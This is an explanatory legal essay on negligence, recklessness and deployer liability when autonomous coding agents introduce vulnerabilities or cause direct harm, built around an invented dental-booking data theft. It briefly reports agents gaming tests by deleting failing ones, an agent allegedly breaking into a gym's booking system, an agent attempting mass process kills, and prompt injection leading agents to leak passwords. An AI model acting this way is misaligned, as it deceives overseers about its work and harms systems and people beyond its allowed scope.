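# The standard of care when autonomous coding agents cause security harm

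## Coding agents, the parties involved, and the line between carelessness and intent

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Devin, is an AI system that carries out software work by itself. It reads existing code, edits files, runs commands and submits the result. Like human programmers, coding agents sometimes write software with security holes, and sometimes they delete or leak data while they work. When somebody loses money or privacy as a result, a court may have to decide who pays. The decision usually depends on the standard of care, which is the level of caution the law demands of someone in the defendant's position. A defendant who falls short of it is negligent, and one who saw the danger and went ahead, or who wanted the harm, faces much more serious legal consequences.

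### A coding agent's working day

An engineer starts by typing a request, such as to fix some failing tests. *How Claude Code works*, the manual for the coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The model uses each result to choose the next step, and one request can lead to dozens of steps. The agent can run any command that the engineer could run from the same terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the engineer can undo a bad edit, but there is no comparable safeguard for what it does to a remote database or a live website.

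The agent can submit its finished edits as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Automated jobs then build and test the new version, and in many companies they also deploy it.

How much of this a human sees depends largely on settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before every file edit and command, and people tire of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify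 replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so engineers guarding their own systems might do better. But the 97% comes from real use. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they look more closely when they have something worth reading.

The next chance for a person to check the agent's work comes when the change is finished. GitHub, the code-hosting site, has a sensible rule for its agent, Copilot. *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, someone other than the engineer who ordered the work must give them. The rule does not apply to projects that require no approvals. By default, the automated jobs also wait for a person to click before they run, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn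 that wait off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the recorded reviews came from AI systems alone, and only about 16% of the pull requests had a human reviewer. These figures overstate the neglect by an unknown amount, because the records don't show whether an engineer read the code before submitting it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026.

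For 40.1% of agent changes in that study, the only reviewer was the engineer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that engineer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. A court would face much the same question, because someone who asked for a feature tends to check only that it works.

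Passing tests may not prove much either. The security non-profit OWASP warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting or weakening the failing tests, and that tests written by the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance.

### The parties and the two kinds of harm

The model developer trains the AI model. The vendor sells the finished agent, which is the model plus the tools that let it read files and run commands. Anthropic is both developer and vendor of Claude Code, but sellers of agents largely take their models from outside suppliers or build on open-source ones, according to Gabison and Xian's *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, on its own systems or a client's. The engineer directs the agent or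 accepts its work; a freelancer can be both deployer and engineer. The victim may be the deployer, its customer, or an unrelated third party. Often there is also an attacker, who is usually a criminal, usually abroad or anonymous, and hardly ever worth suing. This is a large part of why it matters how liability is divided among the other parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also lists the cloud company that hosts the model as a possible defendant.

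The harm comes in two kinds. An introduced vulnerability is a flaw that the agent writes into software. It may sit there for months until an attacker finds it, so a crime comes between the careless act and the loss. Direct harm is damage from the agent's own actions and needs no attacker. Axios describes an Australian user who wanted a place in a full gym class, and whose agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation software and took someone else's place. Break-ins like this also raise questions under hacking statutes. Inside Anthropic, an automated check stopped an agent after it tried to kill processes across about two thousand running workloads and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors.

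Some incidents have features of both. An attacker can hide instructions in a bug report or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them and send out the company's passwords. This counts as direct harm because the agent's own action does the damage, even though an attacker is involved.

### The booking example

We will use one invented case throughout. A small company sells online appointment booking to dental practices. Its engineer asks a coding agent to add a page where patients can see their past and upcoming appointments. The agent writes the page and the code behind it, which fetches each record by its number. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the record belongs to that visitor.

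The agent's tests log in as a patient, fetch that patient's record, and pass. The engineer clicks through the page, sees that it works, and accepts the change. Nobody tests whether one patient can open another's record. Weeks later, a thief with an ordinary patient login changes the record number in a request, receives another patient's record, and writes a short script that copies 40,000 records.

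The booking company is the deployer, and the flaw is an introduced vulnerability. The patients are the most obvious victims, though the dental practices are harmed too. Nobody at the company knew about the flaw before the theft.

### What negligence requires

Negligence is the default claim for people harmed by someone else's carelessness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making everyone responsible for the results of their wilful acts and for injury they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A claimant has to prove four things.

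The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites the usual American rule that a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care. The rule comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of the case law. A car crash fits it easily but stolen dental records do not, so the patients' lawyers would need a further argument for why the booking company owed them a duty.

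The defendant must have committed a breach, meaning that they did less than a reasonable person would have done. In the booking case, the dispute would be whether it was unreasonable to release a page of patient records without once trying to open somebody else's records.

The breach must have caused the harm, and harm of that general kind must have been foreseeable. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks causation is hard to establish in AI cases because it may be unclear whether a loss came from substandard work on the system or from the ordinary flaws of a good system. This problem mostly affects claims against the model developer. Causation looks simpler in a claim against the booking company, since anyone who reads the code can see the missing check and one test would have exposed it.

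Finally, there must be damage of a kind the law compensates. Money spent on a new identity card may count in one state but not another, because negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial loss. English courts use nearly the same elements, which the law firm Bristows lists as duty of care, standard of care, breach, causation and foreseeability.

### The ladder of fault

Negligence needs no guilty mind, so an engineer who was tired but conscientious and well-meaning can still be negligent. The law also recognizes several more serious grades of fault. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) uses the four grades in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Civil courts add gross negligence, which falls between negligence and recklessness and which judges have never defined very precisely.

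The booking company as described is at the bottom, at ordinary negligence, if it is liable at all.

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care. The best-known software example does not involve coding agents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. A Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge pointed to Delta's unproven allegation, which Gizmodo quotes, that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike said, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, that the claim survived only because courts are lenient at this early stage and because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship"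 between the companies.

Recklessness requires that the defendant actually know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Suppose a tester at the booking company had opened a stranger's record a week before launch and reported the problem, but the manager had put the page live because a big customer was waiting. The company's legal position would be far worse than before, even though the code and the theft would be the same.

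Knowledge means that the defendant is practically certain of the harm. The company would have had knowledge if it had spotted the thief's script in its logs, understood what it was doing, and left the page up over the weekend to avoid an outage. In civil law, a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is in the same position as one who wanted it. Purpose is the highest level, and it would apply if the engineer told the agent to leave the check out so that a friend could harvest the records.

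The consequences vary by state, but the usual American pattern is roughly this:

| Grade of fault | Punitive damages (extra, to punish) | Contract terms that cap or waive liability | Liability insurance | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | Usually hold between businesses | Usually pays | Rare |
| Gross negligence | In some states | Many courts refuse to apply them | Usually pays the ordinary damages | Mainly where someone dies |
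| Recklessness | In most states | Courts usually refuse to apply them | Open to dispute | For offences that require only recklessness |
| Knowledge or purpose | Yes | Void | Policies exclude harm that the insured expected or intended | Yes, if a statute covers the act |

This explains why Delta pleaded gross negligence. Its contract with CrowdStrike capped liability, and a finding of gross negligence is one of the few ways around such a clause. Delta is also seeking punitive damages, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The agent vendor's terms do not limit the 40,000 patients' claims, because the patients never agreed to them. But if the patients prove that a small company harmed them on purpose, its insurer may refuse to pay, and the company may have little other money, so claimants' lawyers sometimes have good reason to allege less fault than they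 suspect.

The most important boundary for coding agents is probably the one between negligence and recklessness, and Gervais and Nay expect it to move. They argue that as evidence about how agents behave accumulates, deployers can less plausibly claim they were unaware of the danger. They would reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented and assess releases into high-risk fields under the recklessness standard. They also invoke wilful blindness, the rule that deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. A company that refuses to run an available test because it doesn't want to know the result could fall under that rule.

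In its strongest form, this argument seems to go too far. Every employer knows that human programmers write vulnerabilities, and employing them is not reckless. Recklessness requires a risk that is both known and unjustifiable, and a deployer that knows agents make mistakes and reviews their work accordingly has not disregarded the risk. The argument is much stronger against a deployer that gives an agent production passwords, switches off every approval prompt and reads none of the output.

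### Whose state of mind counts

A coding agent has no place on this ladder because it is not a legal person. It cannot owe a duty, pay damages or go to prison. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). English law has no such statute, but a July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, concluded that AI has no legal personality and that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). An employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, so the booking company cannot escape liability by blaming its engineer, whatever the agent's status.

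Courts therefore look for the state of mind in a human or a company. Judges have long attributed a state of mind to a company based on what its staff knew and how it made decisions, and some have combined what different employees knew separately. Coding agents may leave unusually good evidence. Claude Code, for instance, keeps a plain-text log of every message, command and result on the engineer's machine. A court could use this log to establish which warning appeared and who dismissed it.

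Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention and software has none, a company could shed liability by replacing an employee with an agent. They propose presuming that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require recklessness or knowledge from a human actor, they would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. They argue that the law requires a guilty mind mainly to protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. Their proposal is not current law, and its weakness is that whoever pays is a human or a company of humans, who can be deterred from useful activity like anyone else. Gervais and Nay keep the law's distinctions between mental states and ask what the humans knew when they decided to deploy the agent, which fits existing doctrine better.

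California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability. The booking company could not argue that the agent left out the check on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the omission. That argument would be hard to win because the flaw is so familiar.

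Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. If that rule applied to the booking company, the patients would not have to prove that somebody should have tested the page, and the engineer's diligence would be no defence. They would still have to prove that the missing check led to the theft and that they suffered a loss the law recognises. For now, strict liability is the exception. In England, according to SCL's report, it typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and standalone software like the booking company's falls outside it.

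## How courts decide what care was due, from ordinary people and from professionals

In an American negligence trial, the judge usually tells the jury to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation. The test goes back to the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A farmer had stacked damp hay near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned, and he argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. The judges held that people's judgement varies too much to serve as a standard.

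Courts hold inexperienced people to the same standard of care as everyone else, but they can expect more of someone with expertise. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the newest edition of the case-law summary, a jury takes into account any skill or knowledge the defendant has beyond most people's. An engineer who used to test websites for a living would therefore struggle to argue that they never thought of changing the record number.

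Coding agents also let people with no training publish software. Suppose one of the dentists had built the booking page over a weekend by describing it to an agent. The English case *Wells v. Cooper* (1958) is a fairly close parallel. A householder fitted a new handle to his back door, and a visiting workman pulled it off, lost his balance and fell. The Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job of that kind, rather than with a professional working under contract, and found that he had taken enough care. The judges added that some work is so specialised, and so dangerous if it goes wrong, that a householder should hire an expert. Putting patients' records on the open internet is probably work of that kind.

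### Putting numbers on reasonable care

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is due in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L.

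Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. In an invented example, an outside tester would have charged the booking company $8,000 to attack the new page before launch. The test would have cut the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 1%, and a theft costs $60 per record. A tennis club with 200 members has an agent-written site with the same flaw.

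| | Booking company | Tennis club |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 40,000 | 200 |
| Loss in a theft, at $60 a record | $2,400,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without the test (4%) | $96,000 | $480 |
| Expected yearly loss with the test (1%) | $24,000 | $120 |
| Expected loss the test prevents | $72,000 | $360 |
| Cost of the test | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Was the test due? | Yes | No |

The booking company should have paid for the test, but a reasonable club would not spend $8,000 to save $360. On these figures, the test pays for itself at about 4,445 records.

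Suppose the company had bought the test, but a thief still got in through a subtler flaw that only a further $30,000 audit would have found. The audit could have saved at most the remaining $24,000, so skipping it was not careless, and the patients could win only under strict liability.

Under the formula, the club still owed some care. Someone could have logged in as one member and tried to open another's record, which takes ten minutes. If that test costs $20 and cuts the chance of theft from 4% to 2%, it reduces the expected loss by $240, so the club should have done it. Claimants' lawyers choose which missing precaution to complain about, and they pick the cheapest one that would have worked. With a coding agent, that precaution may be adding one sentence to the request.

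Nobody in a real case has figures this exact, and juries rarely hear the formula. The Restatement (Third) keeps likelihood, severity and burden as the main factors to weigh but drops the multiplication. Hindsight is a bigger problem. In *Software as a Profession*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2020) cites two scholars of autonomous vehicles, Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who expect manufacturers to lose almost every cost-benefit argument over software, because the one improvement that would have prevented the accident always looks cheap compared with the accident. In the booking case, the repair is one line of code, but the company would first have had to discover that the line was missing, so the fair figure for B is the cost of looking for the flaw.

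Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that harm only has to be foreseeable in kind, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what its particular agent would do. They treat the agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. This is the conventional view, and they support it with Australian and English cases and the Restatement. They also argue that no responsible director could approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. That claim calls for some caution because they are proposing a system that does this, but the Hand formula also favors such controls when an agent holds production passwords and revoking its authority would be a small burden.

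### Custom and statutes

The booking company might defend itself by showing that everyone else works the same way. Tug owners tried this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warnings, but neither tug had one, and most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

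Custom is still evidence, and either side can use it. A company can cite its competitors' similar practices in its defence. If competent teams routinely test a page like this with two patient accounts, that is evidence against a company that used only one. But Choi notes that the jury may disregard custom altogether. The finding that users approve 97% of an agent's permission prompts would therefore be a weak defence for an engineer who approved a disastrous one, because the jury could decide that the common practice was careless.

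Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general rules like these can deal with AI and that new statutes mostly do harm, because legislators can't foresee how a technology will develop and large companies end up shaping the rules. The tug case supports this view, since the court needed no radio statute. But the history of software doesn't fit it well, because Choi found that after decades of commercial software, courts had given programmers almost no guidance on which coding practices are unreasonable.

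Unlike custom, a statute can settle whether the defendant breached the duty of care, which American lawyers call negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. The rule applies only if the claimant belongs to the group the statute protects and suffered the kind of harm it aims to prevent, and the defendant has no good excuse. Some states treat a violation only as raising a presumption of negligence or as evidence of it. English courts have no equivalent rule. In England, a breach of statute may support a separate claim if Parliament intended one, and otherwise it is at most evidence of negligence.

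Negligence per se works best with precise rules, but security statutes tend to require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, so the court must still decide what was reasonable. Regulators have the same problem. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring the medical-testing company LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security programme. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, is more useful to the patients. Its security rule requires businesses that handle records for dental practices to limit access to people with access rights, and the booking page let in people without them. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, but Connecticut's Supreme Court held in *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014) that HIPAA's rules may help to show what care a medical practice owed. Written security frameworks that no legislature has adopted carry less weight and count mainly as evidence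 of good practice.

### When the defendant's peers set the standard

Jurors know something about driving a car but very little about removing a gallbladder, so when a patient sues a surgeon, American courts have traditionally told the jury to judge the surgeon by what other surgeons actually do. Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) requires anyone practising a profession or trade to use the "skill and knowledge normally possessed by members of that profession or trade" in similar communities.

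The section's commentary mentions carpenters, electricians and plumbers as well as doctors, so its wording could easily cover programmers. Comparing a programmer with other competent programmers, rather than with people in general, is uncontroversial, but there is disagreement over who decides whether the usual practice is good enough. The jury decides for tug owners, while the profession's own custom is nearly decisive for doctors and lawyers. Choi calls this second standard "customary care" to distinguish it from reasonable care.

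In a claim against a professional, unlike one against an ordinary person, the claimant needs an expert who can testify to what the profession does. The expert's opinion that the defendant should have done better is not enough. If competent practitioners disagree about the right course, the defendant wins. A narrow exception to the need for an expert covers blunders that any layperson can recognise, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

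American courts have occasionally overridden a medical custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman in her early thirties lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had followed the profession's practice of not routinely testing people under 40. Washington's Supreme Court still held them negligent because the test was inexpensive and harmless and the loss was severe. The court was in effect applying the Hand formula. The decision is famous partly because so few courts followed it, and Choi thinks it has had a modest effect on the customary standard.

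England's version comes from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Competent doctors disagreed about whether to use muscle relaxants, and the hospital won even though the doctor had used none. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* states the resulting rule that a professional is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. The Bolam test applies to people who profess to have a special skill, so an English engineer doesn't need a licence to rely on it.

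The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which denied AI legal personality, also deals with professionals who use AI. It covers unintended harm. The statement does not bind courts, but the Taskforce said English judges had directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The Taskforce kept the existing test and gave examples of how a professional might fail it, such as not investigating an AI tool before relying on it or not checking its output for errors. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says professionals should also expect allegations that they chose an unsuitable model or failed to test the AI.

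A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is good at finding tumours. If that decision fails the Bolitho test of logic, the radiologist may be open to criticism. The Law Gazette reports the same conclusion for lawyers. The counterpart in software is an engineer who accepts an agent's code without running an automated security reviewer on it. Once such reviewers are cheap and good at catching missing ownership checks, failing to use one will be much like the tugs' failure to carry radio receivers.

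### Why American courts won't call programmers professionals

Customers have tried to sue computer companies for malpractice since the 1970s. Chatlos Systems bought a computer from National Cash Register to handle its business records, and most of the promised functions never worked. In *Chatlos v. NCR* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey let Chatlos recover for breach of warranty but refused, in a footnote, to create "a new tort called 'computer malpractice'". The judge saw no reason to impose greater liability for work merely because it was technically complex and important to business.

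In 1992 the same federal district gave fuller reasons in a dispute over a billing system that Staten Island Hospital had ordered and never properly received. The judge listed what makes a profession, including long formal training, a licence, a demanding code of ethics and a system for disciplining members who break it, and found that computer consultants had none of these in the required form. A Minnesota court reasoned similarly in *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), pointing to the lack of licensing and standard training.

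The licensing point is hard to answer because no state requires a licence to write software. A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, attracted 81 candidates over five sittings, and ended in 2019.

In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), by contrast, the jury applied a professional standard. A company had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it buy a computer system that its staff could switch on and use, but the system it got did not work that way. The jury found the firm negligent, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The case is a weak precedent for programmers because the defendant was an accounting firm, and courts treat accountants as professionals anyway. Choi also reads the decision as finding harmless error, meaning that the choice of standard did not affect the result. Choi found courts rejecting malpractice claims against programmers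 under the laws of nine states, and no rulings on the point elsewhere.

Tobey suggests in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that this may change, because AI software is replacing people, such as doctors, who can already be held liable for malpractice. That argument is reasonable for a diagnostic system but weak for coding agents, which mostly replace programmers, a group American malpractice law has never covered.

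### Choi's case for a software profession

Choi thinks courts are wrong to define a profession by outward signs like licences and codes of ethics, an approach sociologists abandoned decades ago. In Choi's view, the professional standard exists because in some fields even excellent work often ends badly and outsiders can't tell which failures were blameworthy. Choi would apply the standard to an occupation if bad outcomes are endemic to it, if they come from real uncertainty in its science, and if society needs the work done regardless.

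Choi argues that software meets all three conditions. Every large program contains errors. The field has no agreed way to prevent them or even to measure quality. The main international quality standard lists characteristics that conflict with each other, since the duplication that makes a system reliable can also make it less secure. Even the rules for aircraft software set out a flexible process and do not assure safety. Hardly anyone can avoid depending on software. Courts have cited the lack of agreed methods as a reason to deny programmers professional status, but it is Choi's main reason for granting it.

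Courts once deferred to the customs of architects and structural engineers, as they did to those of doctors, but judges began to trust calculations more as the science of building improved. In a 1953 California case about a roof, the defendant's rafters were 36 inches apart, while the customary gap was 24 inches. The court preferred the defendant's stress calculation to an architect's evidence about custom.

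Choi tests the theory on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor and was given new powers late in its design. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A jury free to judge reasonableness might well find both decisions unreasonable. Under customary care, it would have to ask whether aviation programmers regularly work that way, and the answer might be yes. Choi argues that even such a deferential standard would be an improvement, because liability for bad code is currently close to zero, and that the threat of lawsuits would push programmers to work out their minimum standards.

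Choi's later *AI Malpractice* extends the argument to people who build AI models. Since 2025, Choi has advised the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, on its project on civil liability for AI.

### Engineers who accept an agent's code

Whether an engineer who accepts an agent's work should be judged by the professional standard depends on what accepting it involves. A conscientious reviewer has to judge which of forty changed files to read closely, whether an odd-looking design is a mistake, and when to stop. Jurors will see only the line that the reviewer missed, and measuring the reviewer against customary care would protect against that hindsight. The professional standard could also help victims, because professional negligence claims usually escape the economic loss rule, which blocks many ordinary claims over software.

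Custom is a poor guide to the care due when using coding agents, because hardly any exists. Teams have been accepting agents' code in large quantities for only a couple of years, and practice ranges from careful reading to none. The law gives professionals latitude where their profession has no settled custom, so granting engineers professional status early would most benefit the least careful. The little custom that exists doesn't inspire confidence either, because many agent-written changes in public projects show no recorded human review. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can find such a practice careless even if it is customary. If engineers were held to the profession's customary care instead, an American jury might have to accept the practice, though an English judge could use *Bolitho* to question its logic.

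An engineer who approves code that nobody has read has little claim to the deference that courts give professionals. Courts defer because professional work requires judgement, and Choi accepts that routine tasks may fall outside the professional standard even in law and medicine. In 2015, for example, an appeals court ruled in favour of a lawyer who said that the document review he did, under tight instructions, was not the practice of law. Approving unread code involves even less judgement than that review did.

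A malpractice claim would also expose the engineer to personal liability. Choi answers that engineers could buy insurance or work through limited-liability firms, and that software records show who did what better than hospital or law-firm records do. Coding agents' logs also show this. A log would show that the engineer approved sixty changes on a Friday afternoon, but it might not show that a manager had demanded that many.

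For the booking company, the choice of standard would probably change very little. An expert could explain in a few minutes that competent engineers test for this flaw, and a judge might even treat the omission like a sponge left in a patient, a possibility Choi allows for some of the worst security practices. The standard would matter much more for a flaw that several good reviewers could have looked at and passed. In those cases, courts could take a middle course that doesn't require a new profession. They could compare the engineer with competent engineers, let experts explain what competent engineers do, and leave the jury free to decide that the usual practice is too lax.

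## The view that whoever puts the agent to work answers for its code

A court must apply whichever standard it adopts to somebody's conduct, and the deployer's is the obvious candidate. The booking company chose the task and the agent, and decided what the agent could access and how closely anyone would review the result. It also knew the page would show patients' records. People who hold this view conclude that a court should judge the company as though its own staff had written the code.

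Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues that if companies could blame faulty AI for mistakes they would have to answer for if a human made them, the law would give them a financial incentive to replace people. In *Vibe coding, Real liability*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins tells clients that an organisation is already responsible for the personal information it collects, whether an employee, a contractor or an AI assistant wrote the application.

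In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, the policy writer Dean Ball treats AI models as tools and holds users responsible for what the models do, unless a model goes wildly beyond its assignment. Ball's example of this exception is an agent asked to book a flight that kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive. The exception wouldn't help the booking company, because an agent that forgets an ownership check has done its assigned job badly. An agent that is asked to fix some tests and wipes a customer's database is a harder case.

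Taken literally, "as though its own staff had written the code" goes further than negligence does. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee perfectly, but there must be a person whose carelessness the employer is liable for. If a programmer at the booking company forgets the ownership check, the patients only have to show that a competent programmer would have remembered it, whereas if an agent omits the check, they have to find a careless person, such as whoever wrote the request or reviewed the change.

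Ayres and Balkin compare using AI to employing people, which would close this gap, but their own test is whether the people behind the program took reasonable care, which would not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat the agent as the deployer's instrument, though its argument starts from the rules on when a representative's acts bind the person represented. For now, claimants should assume that they have to prove somebody was careless.

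### What a careful deployer would do

The booking agent needs the project's code and some invented patient records to test with, but not the password to the live database or permission to publish its own work. If it works on a separate copy and makes a mistake, the company loses an afternoon at most. Limits like these matter most for direct harm, because an agent can delete a database in seconds, before a reviewer reads the log. They would not have prevented the missing ownership check.

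Testing and review are the main precautions against introduced vulnerabilities. McDonald Hopkins lists security reviews before release, automated scanning, penetration tests (attacks by hired testers) and code review by experienced programmers. A small company can't do all of this for every change, and under the Hand formula it doesn't have to. It can decide how much checking a change needs based on what the change affects. A new button colour needs only a glance, but code that decides who sees which record needs a test with two patient accounts and a reviewer who understands access control. Deciding by the size of the change would work badly, since the flaw in the booking page is a single missing line.

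Logs could have shown one patient login requesting thousands of records, and they also help a company prove that it was careful. Erin Prest, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026), recommends keeping the prompts and outputs for this purpose, and using AI only where a failure is unlikely to hurt the whole business. Another lawyer in the article, Justine Phillips, says a defence typically starts with written policies. A policy that nobody follows won't help the defence much, and as Blycha and colleagues point out, a document the defendant drafted doesn't determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

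### Where the duty comes from

Claimants whose data was stolen have to show that the company owed them a duty, and American states disagree about whether such a duty exists. The patients' best authority is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Employees of a hospital group alleged that thieves had taken the personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former staff and used them to file false tax returns. The trial judge dismissed the claim, fearing hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and seeing no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data.

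The state's highest court revived the claim. It reasoned that UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and keeping it on an internet-connected system without adequate protection, so UPMC owed the ordinary duty of care that applies to anyone whose acts endanger others. The thieves' crime did not remove that duty, because criminals might well exploit the alleged weaknesses. The economic loss rule did not bar the claim, because the duty existed independently of any contract. The court did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

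In *Dittman*, an employer demanded data from its staff, whereas the patients gave their details to dentists. *Flores v. Aon Corp* (2023), decided by the Appellate Court of Illinois, is closer. Two of the four claimants had given their data to Aon only because it ran their employers' benefits programmes, and the court held that Aon had a duty to protect it. An Illinois court had refused to recognise such a duty in 2010, when state law only required companies to notify victims, but the legislature has since required reasonable security. The *Flores* court also stressed that Aon sold cybersecurity services itself, which a small booking company could use to distinguish the case. A defence lawyer argues on LexBlog that a federal appeals court has settled that no such duty exists in Illinois. That seems too confident, because federal judges can only predict what state law is.

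Georgia courts have reached different results in negligence claims over exposed personal data. In 2013 a state employee accidentally emailed the details of 4,757 benefit applicants to about 1,000 people. Georgia's Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim in 2019 and disapproved earlier language about a duty to all the world, according to the case summary on Midpage. In October 2025 the state's Court of Appeals nevertheless found a duty in *Bland v. Urology of Greater Atlanta*, after patients' data stolen from a medical practice appeared for sale. Berlinger and Cole (2025), in *Emerging issues in data breach litigation*, explain that the court relied on the growth of medical identity theft and the practice's alleged ability to prevent the breach. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) notes that the decision gives no guidance on which security measures would be enough. For California,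 Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Supreme Court Adds to Patchwork of State Data Privacy Laws* quotes a federal court that found the duty "well supported by both common sense and California and Massachusetts law".

This argument largely does not arise under EU and British legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation, in its EU and UK versions, requires appropriate security from both the dental practices and a company that handles records for them.

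Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the *Flores* court said that a violation could serve as evidence of negligence. Chambers describes how state attorneys general use similar laws against companies that mislead people about their security. If the booking company's website promised "bank-grade protection", that promise might be the easiest part of a regulator's case.

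For direct harm, a claimant might prefer to argue negligent selection or supervision. American agency law makes a principal liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. A coding agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, so this is an analogy, but Ayres and Balkin would apply the same idea to anyone who carelessly uses a badly trained or badly controlled program. Ordinary negligence law produces much the same result, and the tool's legal status doesn't matter. For example, a builder who hires a crane too weak for the load is careless in choosing it.

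### California's AB 316

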